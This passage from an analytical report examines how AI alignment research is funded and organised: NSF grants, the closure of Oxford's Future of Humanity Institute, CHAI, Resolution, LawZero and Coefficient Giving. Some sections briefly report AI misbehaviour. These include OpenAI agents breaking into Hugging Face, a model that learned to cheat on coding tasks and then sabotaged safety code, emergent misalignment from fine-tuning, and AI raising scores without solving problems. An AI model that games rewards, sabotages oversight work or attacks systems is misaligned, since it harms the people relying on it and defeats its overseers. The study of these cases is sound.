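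Winning a grant has also become harder. NSF made about 20 per cent fewer new grants in fiscal 2025, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent. An average applicant would have needed about four proposals to win one grant before the change and more than five after it. If each takes a month to write, a professor spends about six more weeks writing proposals for every grant won. Universities don't recover the cost of failed proposals through overhead charges.

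Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, shows how this pressure can affect a new field. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), Anders Sandberg recalls that its researchers felt they had to publish papers other academics would recognise in the early years. The institute produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but some of this work paid the bills by fulfilling grants on subjects its staff considered less important. Members of other departments sat on its hiring panels, so the institute also had to hire people whose work made sense to them.

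The penalty for studying alignment is probably smaller now. Students at Russell's centre published 32 papers in a year, and its researchers published at leading machine-learning conferences. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund drew applicants from 466 institutions. A student can build an ordinary academic career on experiments with language models, but long theoretical projects remain risky because they may produce no papers before the student needs a job.

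### Do grants outlast the models?

Critics of academic research sometimes say that AI moves too fast for it. Real dates support the factual part of this claim:

| Grant or doctorate | Start | End | OpenAI's leading language model at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's founding grant | August 2016 | August 2021 | None | GPT-3 |
| Adam Gleave's doctorate at CHAI | 2017 | 2023 | None | GPT-4 |
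| CHAI's renewed grant | January 2021 | January 2026 | GPT-3 | GPT-5 series |
| NSF's first three-year safety awards | Late 2023 | Late 2026 | GPT-4 | Later than GPT-5.5 |

The dates for the two CHAI grants come from Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation Good Ventures, in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, on the assumption that each five-year period began when the grant was awarded. Gleave started his doctorate before OpenAI released its first GPT model and finished it after ChatGPT made the models famous. NSF posted its call for safety research proposals two weeks before GPT-4 came out.

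The research wasn't necessarily out of date by the time it finished. CHAI's founding grant allowed for topics such as how a machine can learn people's goals by observing them, which isn't tied to a particular model. By 2023 the centre was also studying recommendation systems, weaknesses in deep learning and the safety of language models. The researchers could change direction because their funder had supported a centre rather than a detailed list of experiments. Sandberg draws a similar lesson from FHI, where he found that long-term money with few restrictions was worth more than large sums.

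Late research can also correct earlier mistakes. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match images with text. Other researchers at first credited its success mostly to one part of its training method, but controlled experiments about three years later showed that this part mattered less than they had thought. In the meantime, the field may have neglected better alternatives. The correction might have come sooner if universities had been able to afford those experiments.

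The long gap between proposing a project and getting results does more damage to projects that test a specific model or compete directly with a lab. A group that proposes to find the weaknesses of GPT-4 and gets its first results two years later may be studying a model that few people still use. Funders can reduce this problem by letting researchers switch to newer models without asking permission.

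### Administration at Oxford and Berkeley

Running a grant takes staff, and some universities don't have enough. Allen and Taufer compared how much leading research universities spent on computing research in fiscal 2024. The median was $6.1 million in states that receive little federal research money and $14.9 million in other states. Universities with less money usually have fewer people to prepare budgets and contracts, so professors do more of this work themselves. Short deadlines make it harder. In March 2026, the US energy department opened a $293 million call for research on AI in science and gave applicants about six weeks.

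The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ran into trouble at Oxford, one of the world's richest universities. Its research was broad, but it hired researchers for technical AI safety as early as 2011. Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, worked on the subject there. In 2018 Open Philanthropy made a grant of £13.3 million, and the donation behind it was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

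According to Sandberg, much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The faculty had little capacity to handle hiring, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Hiring senior people from other disciplines had already been nearly impossible, although by then most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers. One administrator counted 308 emails needed to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

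The institute's AI governance group, its largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape these restrictions and became an independent non-profit. Other researchers left as their contracts ended. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to the Oxford Times, Bostrom described the end as "death by bureaucracy".

Oxford has said much less in public. Its spokesperson told Oxford Times that the university regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided on that basis to close the institute. In another statement, reported in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university called the decision difficult and praised the institute's contribution. Neither statement explains the freeze or responds to the complaints about administration.

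Sandberg's account is therefore the more detailed one, but it comes from one side of the dispute, and he acknowledges that it isn't unbiased. He also blames the institute, which he says put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty and several times badly misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages. It also kept working informally after it had grown too large for that. The faculty could reasonably have worried about whether the institute could manage more staff.

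Cherwell also discusses the scandal over a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996. The email became public in January 2023, about three years after the freeze began, so it can't have caused the freeze. It could have influenced the decision later that year not to renew contracts, but Oxford hasn't said that it did.

FHI's largest funder also funded CHAI, which is still running. Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) describes plans to invite about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop. CHAI also fitted into its university more naturally than FHI did. Russell was an established professor of computer science, and his centre is part of Berkeley's main AI research lab, so most of the people it wanted to hire suited the department around it.

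The Center for Human-Compatible AI had help from an outside non-profit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which could hire people and buy things without going through the university. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 to set up a computing cluster for the centre and hire a part-time administrator to help run it. Another $705,000 went partly to machine-learning researchers on BERI's payroll, and Open Philanthropy later gave $500,000 to support the centre's interns. According to the centre's *Our People*, BERI also employs Russell's assistant.

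This arrangement probably saved the centre a lot of time, but it can't fully explain why the centre survived and FHI didn't, because BERI worked with FHI too. BERI could not change who controlled contracts and hiring at Oxford. A supportive department may have mattered more.

CHAI has also remained smaller than its director hoped. In 2016 Russell thought its budget could eventually grow to about $7 million a year. The renewed grant provided about $2.4 million a year, and the centre has relied mainly on donors. It held its first government-funded workshop, with NSF's support, in October 2022, six years after it opened.

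## Are universities and non-profits well placed to do or fund this research?

Universities and non-profits are well placed to develop alignment theory, study open-weight models and check what AI labs say about their own systems. They can do much less about how the labs train their largest models. Universities rarely pay for this work themselves, so the funding debate is mostly about philanthropists and governments. Philanthropists are quicker than governments and more willing to take risks. But Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of philanthropic AI safety funding in 2025, and much of the future money will probably come from shares in the labs.

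### The case for working outside the labs

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, to analyse the attack. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. This finding would have been easier to doubt if it had come from OpenAI itself. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. But Redwood and METR needed OpenAI's cooperation, and a lab can choose not to invite outside researchers after a future incident.

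Universities also employ experts whom AI labs have little reason to hire. Britain's Alignment Project covers complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, according to OpenAI. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new non-profit whose founders include cryptographers. People once judged a cipher mainly by whether anyone had broken it. Modern cryptographers define what an attacker can do and what must stay secret, then prove that a scheme meets the definition under stated assumptions. RESI wants to do the same for AI safety and to prove which goals are impossible. The comparison may not hold, because it is much easier to define "the attacker learns nothing about the message" than "the system does what people intend".

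Organisations outside the labs train many of the field's new researchers. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some Stanford-linked students were running on the side, with five fellows in its first cohort. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time, accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Some of them would surely have entered the field anyway, since MATS picks people who are already keen. But the labs have hired some of its alumni, so they benefit from training that a philanthropist paid for.

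Bad news is also easier to publish from outside a lab. This was one reason Geoffrey Irving and his co-founders set up Resolution as an independent non-profit. Another, according to Resolution, is that safety research at the labs has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Someone might join a lab intending to work on something different and still end up helping with urgent problems in current models.

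However, researchers outside the labs have less compute, lower pay and worse access to models. They also exchange ideas slowly. If separate groups share their results every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get six chances to build on one another's work, while a team that meets every week gets about 150. Most weekly meetings won't produce anything, so the real difference is smaller, but the slow exchange is still a serious problem for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

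### Which institutions suit which work

Theory needs little equipment, so outsiders can compete with the labs. One example is work on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. A dishonest system might win by making an argument so tangled that its honest opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which, under certain assumptions, the honest system can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. Irving was then at the UK AI Security Institute and his co-authors were at Google DeepMind, so labs do some theory too.

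Studies of open-weight models suit universities and small non-profits particularly well. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Truthful AI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, led the work, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service as well as open models. A few months later, a team including researchers from Imperial College London and Google DeepMind produced the same effect in a model with only 500 million parameters, an experiment that a student could repeat on one GPU.

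Changes to large-scale training are much harder to study from outside. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model began to misbehave in other ways after it learned to cheat in coding environments the company had used to train its real products. In 12 per cent of tests, it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this. Only Anthropic had those environments and could apply the remedy directly to its next model.

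Outsiders can sometimes test a change to training at a smaller scale. In 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing texts about dangerous biology from the data. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on the removed material. This result concerns misuse rather than alignment.

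| Type of work | Best placed | Recent result | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Universities and non-profits, with some strong lab teams | Debate that doesn't give the dishonest side a computing advantage (2025) | UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind |
| Open-weight models | Universities and non-profits | Emergent misalignment in a very small model (2025) | Imperial College London, Google DeepMind and others |
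| Evaluation of closed models | Non-profits and government institutes, if labs cooperate | Analysis of the Hugging Face attack (2026) | METR, Redwood Research |
| Changes to large-scale training | Labs | Cheating on code leads to sabotage (2025) | Anthropic |
| Automated research | Labs for experiments; less clear for theory | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research (August 2026, company's own measure) | Anthropic |

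Lab researchers contributed to most of these results, including two of the three in areas where outsiders have the advantage. A rule that barred public or philanthropic funding for joint projects would therefore exclude some of the best work.

### Resolution's plan

Resolution is the largest test so far of whether a non-profit can do alignment research at something like a lab's pace. Its grant from Coefficient, $108 million guaranteed and $52 million conditional, is slightly more than Coefficient gave to all technical AI safety research in 2025.

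Resolution considers most alignment work at the labs reactive. A lab finds a failure and fixes it, but doesn't learn when the fix will stop working. This becomes dangerous with a superintelligent system, because developers can test it only in situations they control.

A mathematical guarantee about training would give them a reason to trust it elsewhere. Suppose, as a made-up example, that after *n* rounds of debate a model's chance of unsafe behaviour is at most

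risk = *ε* + *c* ÷ √*n*.

More training lowers the risk towards *ε*, which might be tolerably small. But nobody can tell how much training is enough without knowing *c*. If *c* is 10, a million rounds bring the risk to within 0.01 of *ε*. If *c* is 1,000, it takes ten billion. Resolution aims to prove guarantees for idealised training, then make real training resemble the ideal as closely as possible. It does not expect to prove such guarantees for neural networks.

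Irving and his colleagues don't know of any single approach that is very likely to work, so they want to pursue several in one organisation. The approaches might help each other. In debate, for example, game theory may show that honesty is the best strategy for both systems, but this doesn't help if training never leads them to it. Learning theory, the speciality of the Timaeus researchers who joined Resolution, might show which strategies training can reach and when to intervene.

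A large organisation can also afford better security, which labs may demand before they share their most capable models. To keep some variety, Resolution will let each research director choose a direction and hire a team. But all the directors report to Irving and depend on the same funder, so their projects are less independent than those of separate non-profits.

Resolution acknowledges that it may hurt other groups by hiring their best people, and says the field already lacks experienced researchers to found new organisations. It doesn't plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring, so universities and programmes such as MATS will have to train them while losing some of the people who could do the training. Daniel Murfet, one of the founders, had already given up a permanent university post to work at Timaeus.

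Resolution pays much more than universities and most non-profits, though its pay won't match the value of lab shares. It will spend its remaining money mainly on AI models and on chips for small and medium-sized experiments, and won't do large training runs. If it averages 50 staff and each costs $1 million a year including compute, its guaranteed $108 million will last about two years.

### What would show that Resolution works?

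An organization's growth is easy to measure but is weak evidence of how well it does this research. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months. Many had come from Timaeus or the UK institute, so the field gained far fewer than 30 researchers. The extra $52 million won't show how good Resolution's research is either, because the published conditions concern hiring and compute rather than findings.

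It would be much more impressive if a lab changed how it trains a leading model because of Resolution's work. Resolution itself says that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected deep learning at that scale. Such a change could take years, so donors also need an earlier test. Resolution could publicly predict when a model trained in a certain way will start to misbehave, and let another group run the experiment on an open-weight model. Several correct predictions about failures that ordinary tests had missed would be good evidence for the theory.

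A proof that a popular method can't work would also count as a success, if its assumptions fit real models. Astral Codex Ten mentions that Resolution wants a culture of celebrating negative results. That may become difficult, because Resolution also hopes to raise at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million if its early work goes well, and publishing a negative result about its own methods would put that funding at risk.

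### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. LawZero is designing a new kind of AI system, whereas Resolution mainly aims to explain existing ones. The UK AI Security Institute's grant supports part of LawZero's work.

Bengio wants the finished system to act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before each action, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. The estimates would have to be very accurate. If an agent takes a million actions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, about 100 of them will cause harm, and a guardrail that blocks only riskier actions would stop none of them.

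LawZero can test the idea on small open models, but Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The final version would therefore need training on roughly the scale of a leading commercial model, which would cost more than $30 million. Bengio hopes that a successful demonstration will persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for it. A non-profit is a good place to develop the design, since labs earn their money from agents and have less reason to build AI that isn't an agent. LawZero will probably need a partner with far more compute to finish it.

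### Does automation favour whoever has the most compute?

AI systems that do research could help small organisations, which could rent them instead of competing for staff. But these systems could also increase the labs' lead, because the labs have more chips and can use new models first. In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic's safety research may have used compute worth more than twice Resolution's grant.

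The value of all that compute depends on how much of the work still needs a person. Let *h* be the share of a project's time that needs human judgement, and *k* the factor by which AI systems speed up everything else. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*).

If people are needed for a fifth of the work, using AI to make the rest 10 times faster speeds up the whole project 3.6 times, and making it 100 times faster speeds it up 4.8 times. A lab with far more AI labour would therefore finish only a little sooner. If people are needed for only a fiftieth of the work, going from 10 to 100 times faster raises the overall speed-up from about 8.5 to 34, so the lab with more AI labour would finish four times as fast.

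Resolution thinks alignment research still needs a lot of human judgement. Coding agents improved quickly from late 2025, which made automated experiments feasible, and in 2026 frontier models made real progress in mathematics, including an answer to a well-known question of Paul Erdős about distances between points. But the mathematical problems were clearly stated, whereas alignment researchers often have to work out which theorem is worth proving or which experiment would be informative. Current models are worse at this than the best people.

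Irving and his colleagues hope that theory will make mistakes easier to catch, since a bad idea would have to survive both an attempted proof and an experiment. They aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the models are honestly trying to help. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, on the danger of errors that human reviewers can't easily spot.

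For now, automation probably favours the labs most in experiments with a clear score, where a company can run thousands of variations and keep the best. Even there, an AI system may find a way to raise the score without solving the problem. In theory, a small group with good judgement can still compete, as long as the labs sell it access to capable models. Competing will get harder if the models' judgement improves, because compute will then replace more of what the group's people contribute.

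### Speed and risk in philanthropic funding

Coefficient approved Resolution's grant in six weeks, while NSF aims to make funding decisions within six months. Coefficient also guaranteed Resolution about 80 times the amount of the Alignment Project's largest awards.

Philanthropists also began funding alignment research early. Berger told Smith that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but no majority support or paying customers, and alignment research fitted that description well in 2015.

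A funder that decides in six weeks has little time to consult reviewers from outside its circle, who may notice problems that its staff miss. Irving's long record made a fast decision safer, but a less famous researcher with an equally good plan might not get the same treatment.

### Dependence on one donor

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. If they lost interest in AI safety, many organisations would be in trouble at once, and Resolution would lose its only funder. Coefficient's dominance also affects researchers it never funds, because those who think it has the wrong idea about alignment have few other places to apply and little reason to criticise it in public.

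Many people in the field share assumptions as well as a funder. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a community that grew out of effective altruism and the study of existential risk. Its members meet through web forums and career advice, forecast AI progress, do research and enter prize competitions, and these activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues argue that properly evaluating the community's claims about AI requires understanding the moral convictions behind them.

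When one funder has chosen most of the researchers, their agreement about which risks matter is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who came to the subject separately. This does not prove their claims wrong, and critics can repeat their experiments on language models, which give the same results whoever pays for them. Journalism has a similar problem. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* examines the money that may soon reach the movement, and discloses that Coefficient is the outlet's primary funder.

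Berger replies in his annual letter that Coefficient spreads its AI grants across many approaches and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. He also warns his staff against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". In 2025, Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, about a fifth of its giving to all causes. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes him saying he doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" among the new philanthropists. Coefficient already plays such a role in AI safety, so he will be right about that field only if other donors' giving grows faster than Coefficient's.

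### Wealth that comes from the labs

Funding from other donors may well grow faster, but many of them will have made their money from AI labs. Anthropic sold shares to the public in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at that price. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that pledges by the founders, staff and company cover about 20 per cent of its shares, or $300 billion at the same price. If donors spent a thousandth of that on alignment each year, they would spend $300 million, five times the estimate for all governments.

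They may spend much less. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some care more about global poverty or animals. Anthropic will put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which it will own outright. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic may use the fund to address AI's effects on jobs, and that much of its safety research will continue inside the company.

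*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of the labs increasingly depends on the labs' share prices. If a non-profit found a serious flaw in Claude and Anthropic's shares fell, the non-profit's donors could lose money. Most grantees would publish anyway, but they might hesitate over important findings that were still uncertain.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. It owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's team that covers AI safety. Olson values the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, although investors have since valued the company more highly. Even at $130 billion, a 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation $1.3 billion, ten times the grants it had announced by mid-2026. But it is also the only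 philanthropic funder that could order a lab to act on its grantees' findings.

Coefficient has tried to reduce its conflicts of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and he and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* put its value at about $500 million in November 2025, and quoted Tuna as wanting to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple can no longer profit personally from the stake, but the money available for their giving still rises with Anthropic's share price. The company's valuation has roughly quadrupled since February 2026 alone, so the stake may now be worth $2 billion or more.

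Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a newer policy that goes further. Coefficient will normally donate any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the malaria charity immediately, so it would have no financial reason to protect an AI company it had invested in. It would still have personal ties to Anthropic, where its co-founder Holden Karnofsky works and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is a founder and senior executive. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But it expects to receive money from Anthropic's staff, and should probably disclose how much of each AI grant comes from them.

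### Accountability and permanence

Public funders have to answer to people outside the field. Congress can question NSF's director about what the agency's grants achieved. Citizens can vote against a government whose research spending they dislike, but they have no say over what Moskovitz and Tuna fund. Accountability matters less for a theorem about debate than for grants that pay people to influence AI laws, and the same philanthropic budgets fund both.

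Public funders aren't always more open than private ones. Britain's institute gave no reason for dropping its second round of alignment grants and hasn't published what most of its partners contributed, while Coefficient lists many of its grants and their amounts online. The main difference is that a parliamentary committee could make the institute explain its decisions, whereas no one can make Coefficient do so.

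Governments can also fund research indefinitely, while a donor's money may run out. Moskovitz's fortune and the foundation he shares with Tuna hold roughly $21 billion, according to Forbes India, and the two want to give most of it away as quickly as they can. Coefficient is on track to spend $2 billion this year across all its causes, and at that rate the money would last about ten years if it didn't grow. But government programmes are often short. NSF's safety programme had only two deadlines and the Alignment Project has had one round, whereas Open Philanthropy committed to the Berkeley centre for ten years.

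Berger says that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropists can support experts whom regulators might later hire. So far, however, his own organisation, Coefficient, has helped to move people out of government. Its grant now pays Irving and several colleagues who used to work for the British government.

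## How could public money move more researchers to alignment?

Public money can draw scientists to a new subject, but in medicine it has taken large sums to get them to change topics even slightly, and grant winners tended to return to their old topics within a few years. A government that wants more alignment research would probably do best to recruit from related fields, such as formal verification and game theory, and to fund researchers for more than one round of grants. It can also offer compute, access to models, training and permanent posts. The best mix depends heavily on how soon the government expects advanced AI.

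### The price of changing a scientist's subject

The best evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Many NIH applicants choose their own topics, but the agency also issues targeted calls that each set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study.

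He first needed a measure of how far a call was from a scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm that scores two documents, *a* and *b*, by the topics they share:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*ⱼ(*a*) × *w*ⱼ(*b*), where *w*ⱼ(*x*) = *λ*ⱼ(*x*) × √(1 ÷ *f*ⱼ).

The sum runs over all topics *j*. The term *λ*ⱼ(*x*) rises with the number of times topic *j* appears in document *x*, and *f*ⱼ is how common the topic is in the whole literature. Two documents therefore score highly if both often mention a rare topic. If two topics appear equally often in both documents, but one is 100 times rarer in the literature, the rarer one adds 100 times as much to the score.

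Myers then looked at which calls scientists applied to. How often they passed up well-funded calls on unfamiliar topics indicates how much extra money they would need to apply. The similarity between a call's topic and a scientist's own work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity affected the decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

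A scientist would need four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to accept a topic one standard deviation further from past work, according to the abstract of an early version in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a small step, which ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, compares to testing a vaccine against a different virus with the same animals and approach. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a 30 per cent change would cost about $4 million, more than any of NIH's common grants.

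Competition also affects whether researchers apply, because it lowers what they can expect to win. ACSH reports that adding one competitor deterred scientists about as much as cutting the funding by $80,000. A funder can therefore attract researchers by accepting more proposals as well as by offering bigger grants.

Myers tested whether the money changed scientists' research by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. If alignment researchers behave the same way, NSF's two deadlines and Britain's single round will have little lasting effect unless other funders pay for later work.

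Changing subject probably costs less in computer science than in biomedicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while someone who verifies software can start studying language models on the computers they already use. Britain's alignment fund drew over 800 applications although its average grant was only about £450,000. This could mean that changing subject costs little, that most applicants were already working close to alignment, or that they changed the description of their work more than the work itself. The similarity measure can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts words, and a relabelled project would also use alignment terms.

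Targeted calls can still be a good investment when switching costs are high. Myers found that the scientists who applied to them were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra expense. Calls can also influence applicants who don't win. In a study of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for joint research projects, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019) found that applicants, whether or not they received a grant, later published more than comparable scientists who hadn't applied. Britain's fund turned down more than 700 applications, and some of those teams may pursue their ideas anyway.

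### What happens to researchers who move

Researchers who change subject also tend to produce less influential work. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) found this across millions of papers and patents. It measured each paper's change of subject by comparing the journals it cited with those its author had cited in recent work. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites entirely different journals scores 1.

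They then counted how often papers reached the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year. About 7.4 per cent of the papers closest to the author's past work did so, compared with about 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it. The penalty has grown over the past five decades, and it also held during the Covid-19 pandemic, when scientists from many fields rushed to study the virus.

These figures may exaggerate the penalty for changing fields. An outside review, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), argues that the research underexplores the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the pattern. Citations are also a poor measure of value in a neglected field. The figures above imply that a distant move cuts the chance of a highly cited paper to about three-tenths of what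 it would otherwise be. A government should still pay for the move if a good alignment paper is worth more than about 3.4 times as much to society as a good paper in the researcher's old subject. Anyone who accepts even a small chance of catastrophe would probably think it is.

People who change disciplines are at a disadvantage even if they move before they specialise. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that doctoral programmes are less likely to admit applicants from other disciplines, and that those admitted are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. If that effect is real, a funder could help cheaply by paying alignment researchers to supervise short projects for students from mathematics or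 economics, who would then have a suitable referee.

Contacts also seem to help established scientists change research topics. Gautheron (2023) studied how physicists' research interests changed and found that the effort of learning a new topic influenced which topics they moved to. Physicists with more diverse contacts changed their interests more, while those with more power in their field kept steadier research agendas. Famous professors may therefore be the hardest people for a new fund to move, though they are the recruits a government would most like to announce.

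### Would a large fund attract the wrong work?

Some alignment researchers would rather have no public funding than a lot of it. They expect a large fund to attract people whose projects are about alignment only in name. They worry less about wasted money than about these people coming to outnumber everyone else, because they would then review the grants, train the students and set the standards for success. Good work would continue, but newcomers and officials would struggle to find it. Cancer research can survive a lot of useless work because clinical trials eventually show which drugs help patients. Alignment has no comparable test for the systems that worry people most, which don't exist yet.

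A made-up example shows how reviewing could get worse. Suppose a share *q* of reviewers can recognise useful work. They approve 60 per cent of useful proposals and 20 per cent of relabelled ones. The other reviewers can't tell the difference and approve 40 per cent of both. With one reviewer per proposal, the success rates are

useful: 0.6 × *q* + 0.4 × (1 − *q*)

relabelled: 0.2 × *q* + 0.4 × (1 − *q*).

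When nine in ten reviewers know the subject, useful proposals succeed 58 per cent of the time and relabelled ones 22 per cent. When only one in ten does, the rates are 42 and 38 per cent, so applicants gain little by doing useful work. If successful applicants become the next reviewers, each funding round makes the next one worse.

Defenders of public funding reply that this problem comes from a fund's size and the subject's difficulty, and has little to do with who pays. Philanthropic grantmakers also rely on superficial signs of quality and seldom examine the technical details. Universities have long supported very specialised research that politicians don't understand. France, for example, funds unusually many permanent academic posts and has won about a fifth of all Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics.

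The French example is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians can check each other's proofs, but a proof about alignment can be correct and still have nothing to do with real AI systems. The reply works better for experiments. For example, other groups can test whether a method for detecting lies in a language model works. But a funder that pays only for what it can measure may neglect dangers that don't yet appear in any experiment, which is a large part of what the critics fear.

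The objection is also weaker for a smaller fund. The critics were discussing $100 billion a year, about 1,000 times the $100 million budget considered below. That budget is smaller than what philanthropists already give to technical safety research, so it could hardly set the field's standards by itself. Even if 90% of it went to relabelled work, the remaining $10 million would help, provided the relabelled work did not hinder alignment research.

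The funder can also keep *q* high by choosing its reviewers instead of drawing them from the growing pool of grant winners. Myers notes that NIH convenes a separate panel for each targeted call. But whoever picks the panel has to know the field well, and a small group of experts may share blind spots.

Critics also warn that a public fund might speed up the technology it is meant to make safe, because work on making models more reliable can also make them more capable. Better reviewing would only partly solve this problem. A government could reduce the risk by giving lower priority to projects that a lab would fund anyway.

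### The nanotechnology surge

Nanotechnology is an example of relabelling. Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for it between fiscal 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The original vision was to build machines atom by atom. By 2003 the chemist Mark Ratner, author of a popular introduction to the subject, was complaining that scientists were doing ordinary chemistry, biology and materials science at small scales and "dressing (their research) up" with the new name, as *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003) reports.

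In interviews for *Toxicology as a nanoscience?*, a German toxicologist said that an application was much more likely to succeed if it said "nano" rather than "ultrafine", the older word for very small particles. Another called the use of "nano" a fashion and a proposal strategy. The new word helped because funders paid more generously for research on manufactured nanoparticles than for similar research on particles from combustion.

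This habit extends beyond nanotechnology. A quantum physicist interviewed for *Hype in Science Communication* (2023) said the funding system forces scientists into "twisting a little bit your story". According to *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research*, funders often encourage exaggerated language and sometimes explicitly require it.

None of these sources gives the share of nanotechnology money that went to relabelled work. The toxicologists' research may have been useful under either name. A scientist who knows how soot damages lungs can easily switch to studying manufactured particles, and the funder gets relevant expertise. Relabelling does harm when it displaces work that the funder wanted and nobody else would do, as Ratner thought had happened to atom-by-atom machines.

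The surge also had lasting effects. Kulkarni (2007), in *Nano-Bio-Genesis*, describes new centralised programmes and facilities, with work increasingly concentrated in selected laboratories. By 2013 fewer researchers were presenting their ideas as "nano", but the field was there to stay, according to Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013). Even a mature field can waste effort, though. *Better nanoscience through open, collaborative, and critical discussions* describes thousands of articles on adding substances to graphene, a form of carbon, that brought little progress. Graphene researchers can at least measure whether a material performs better, so wasted effort is easier to recognise there than in alignment.

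This experience suggests that a call for alignment research should be narrow and fund specified questions. Politics often makes calls broader. In Myers's example, Congress asked NIH for research on Zika after the 2016–17 outbreak, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a much broader call for countermeasures against many pathogens. A request for alignment research could likewise become a call for "trustworthy AI" research, which far more applicants can claim to do already.

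### Nine ways to spend or raise the money

Grants help only where a lack of money for the topic is the main obstacle. The table matches each funding instrument with the problem it could solve and gives approximate costs.

| Instrument | Obstacle | Cost | Record | Likely failure |
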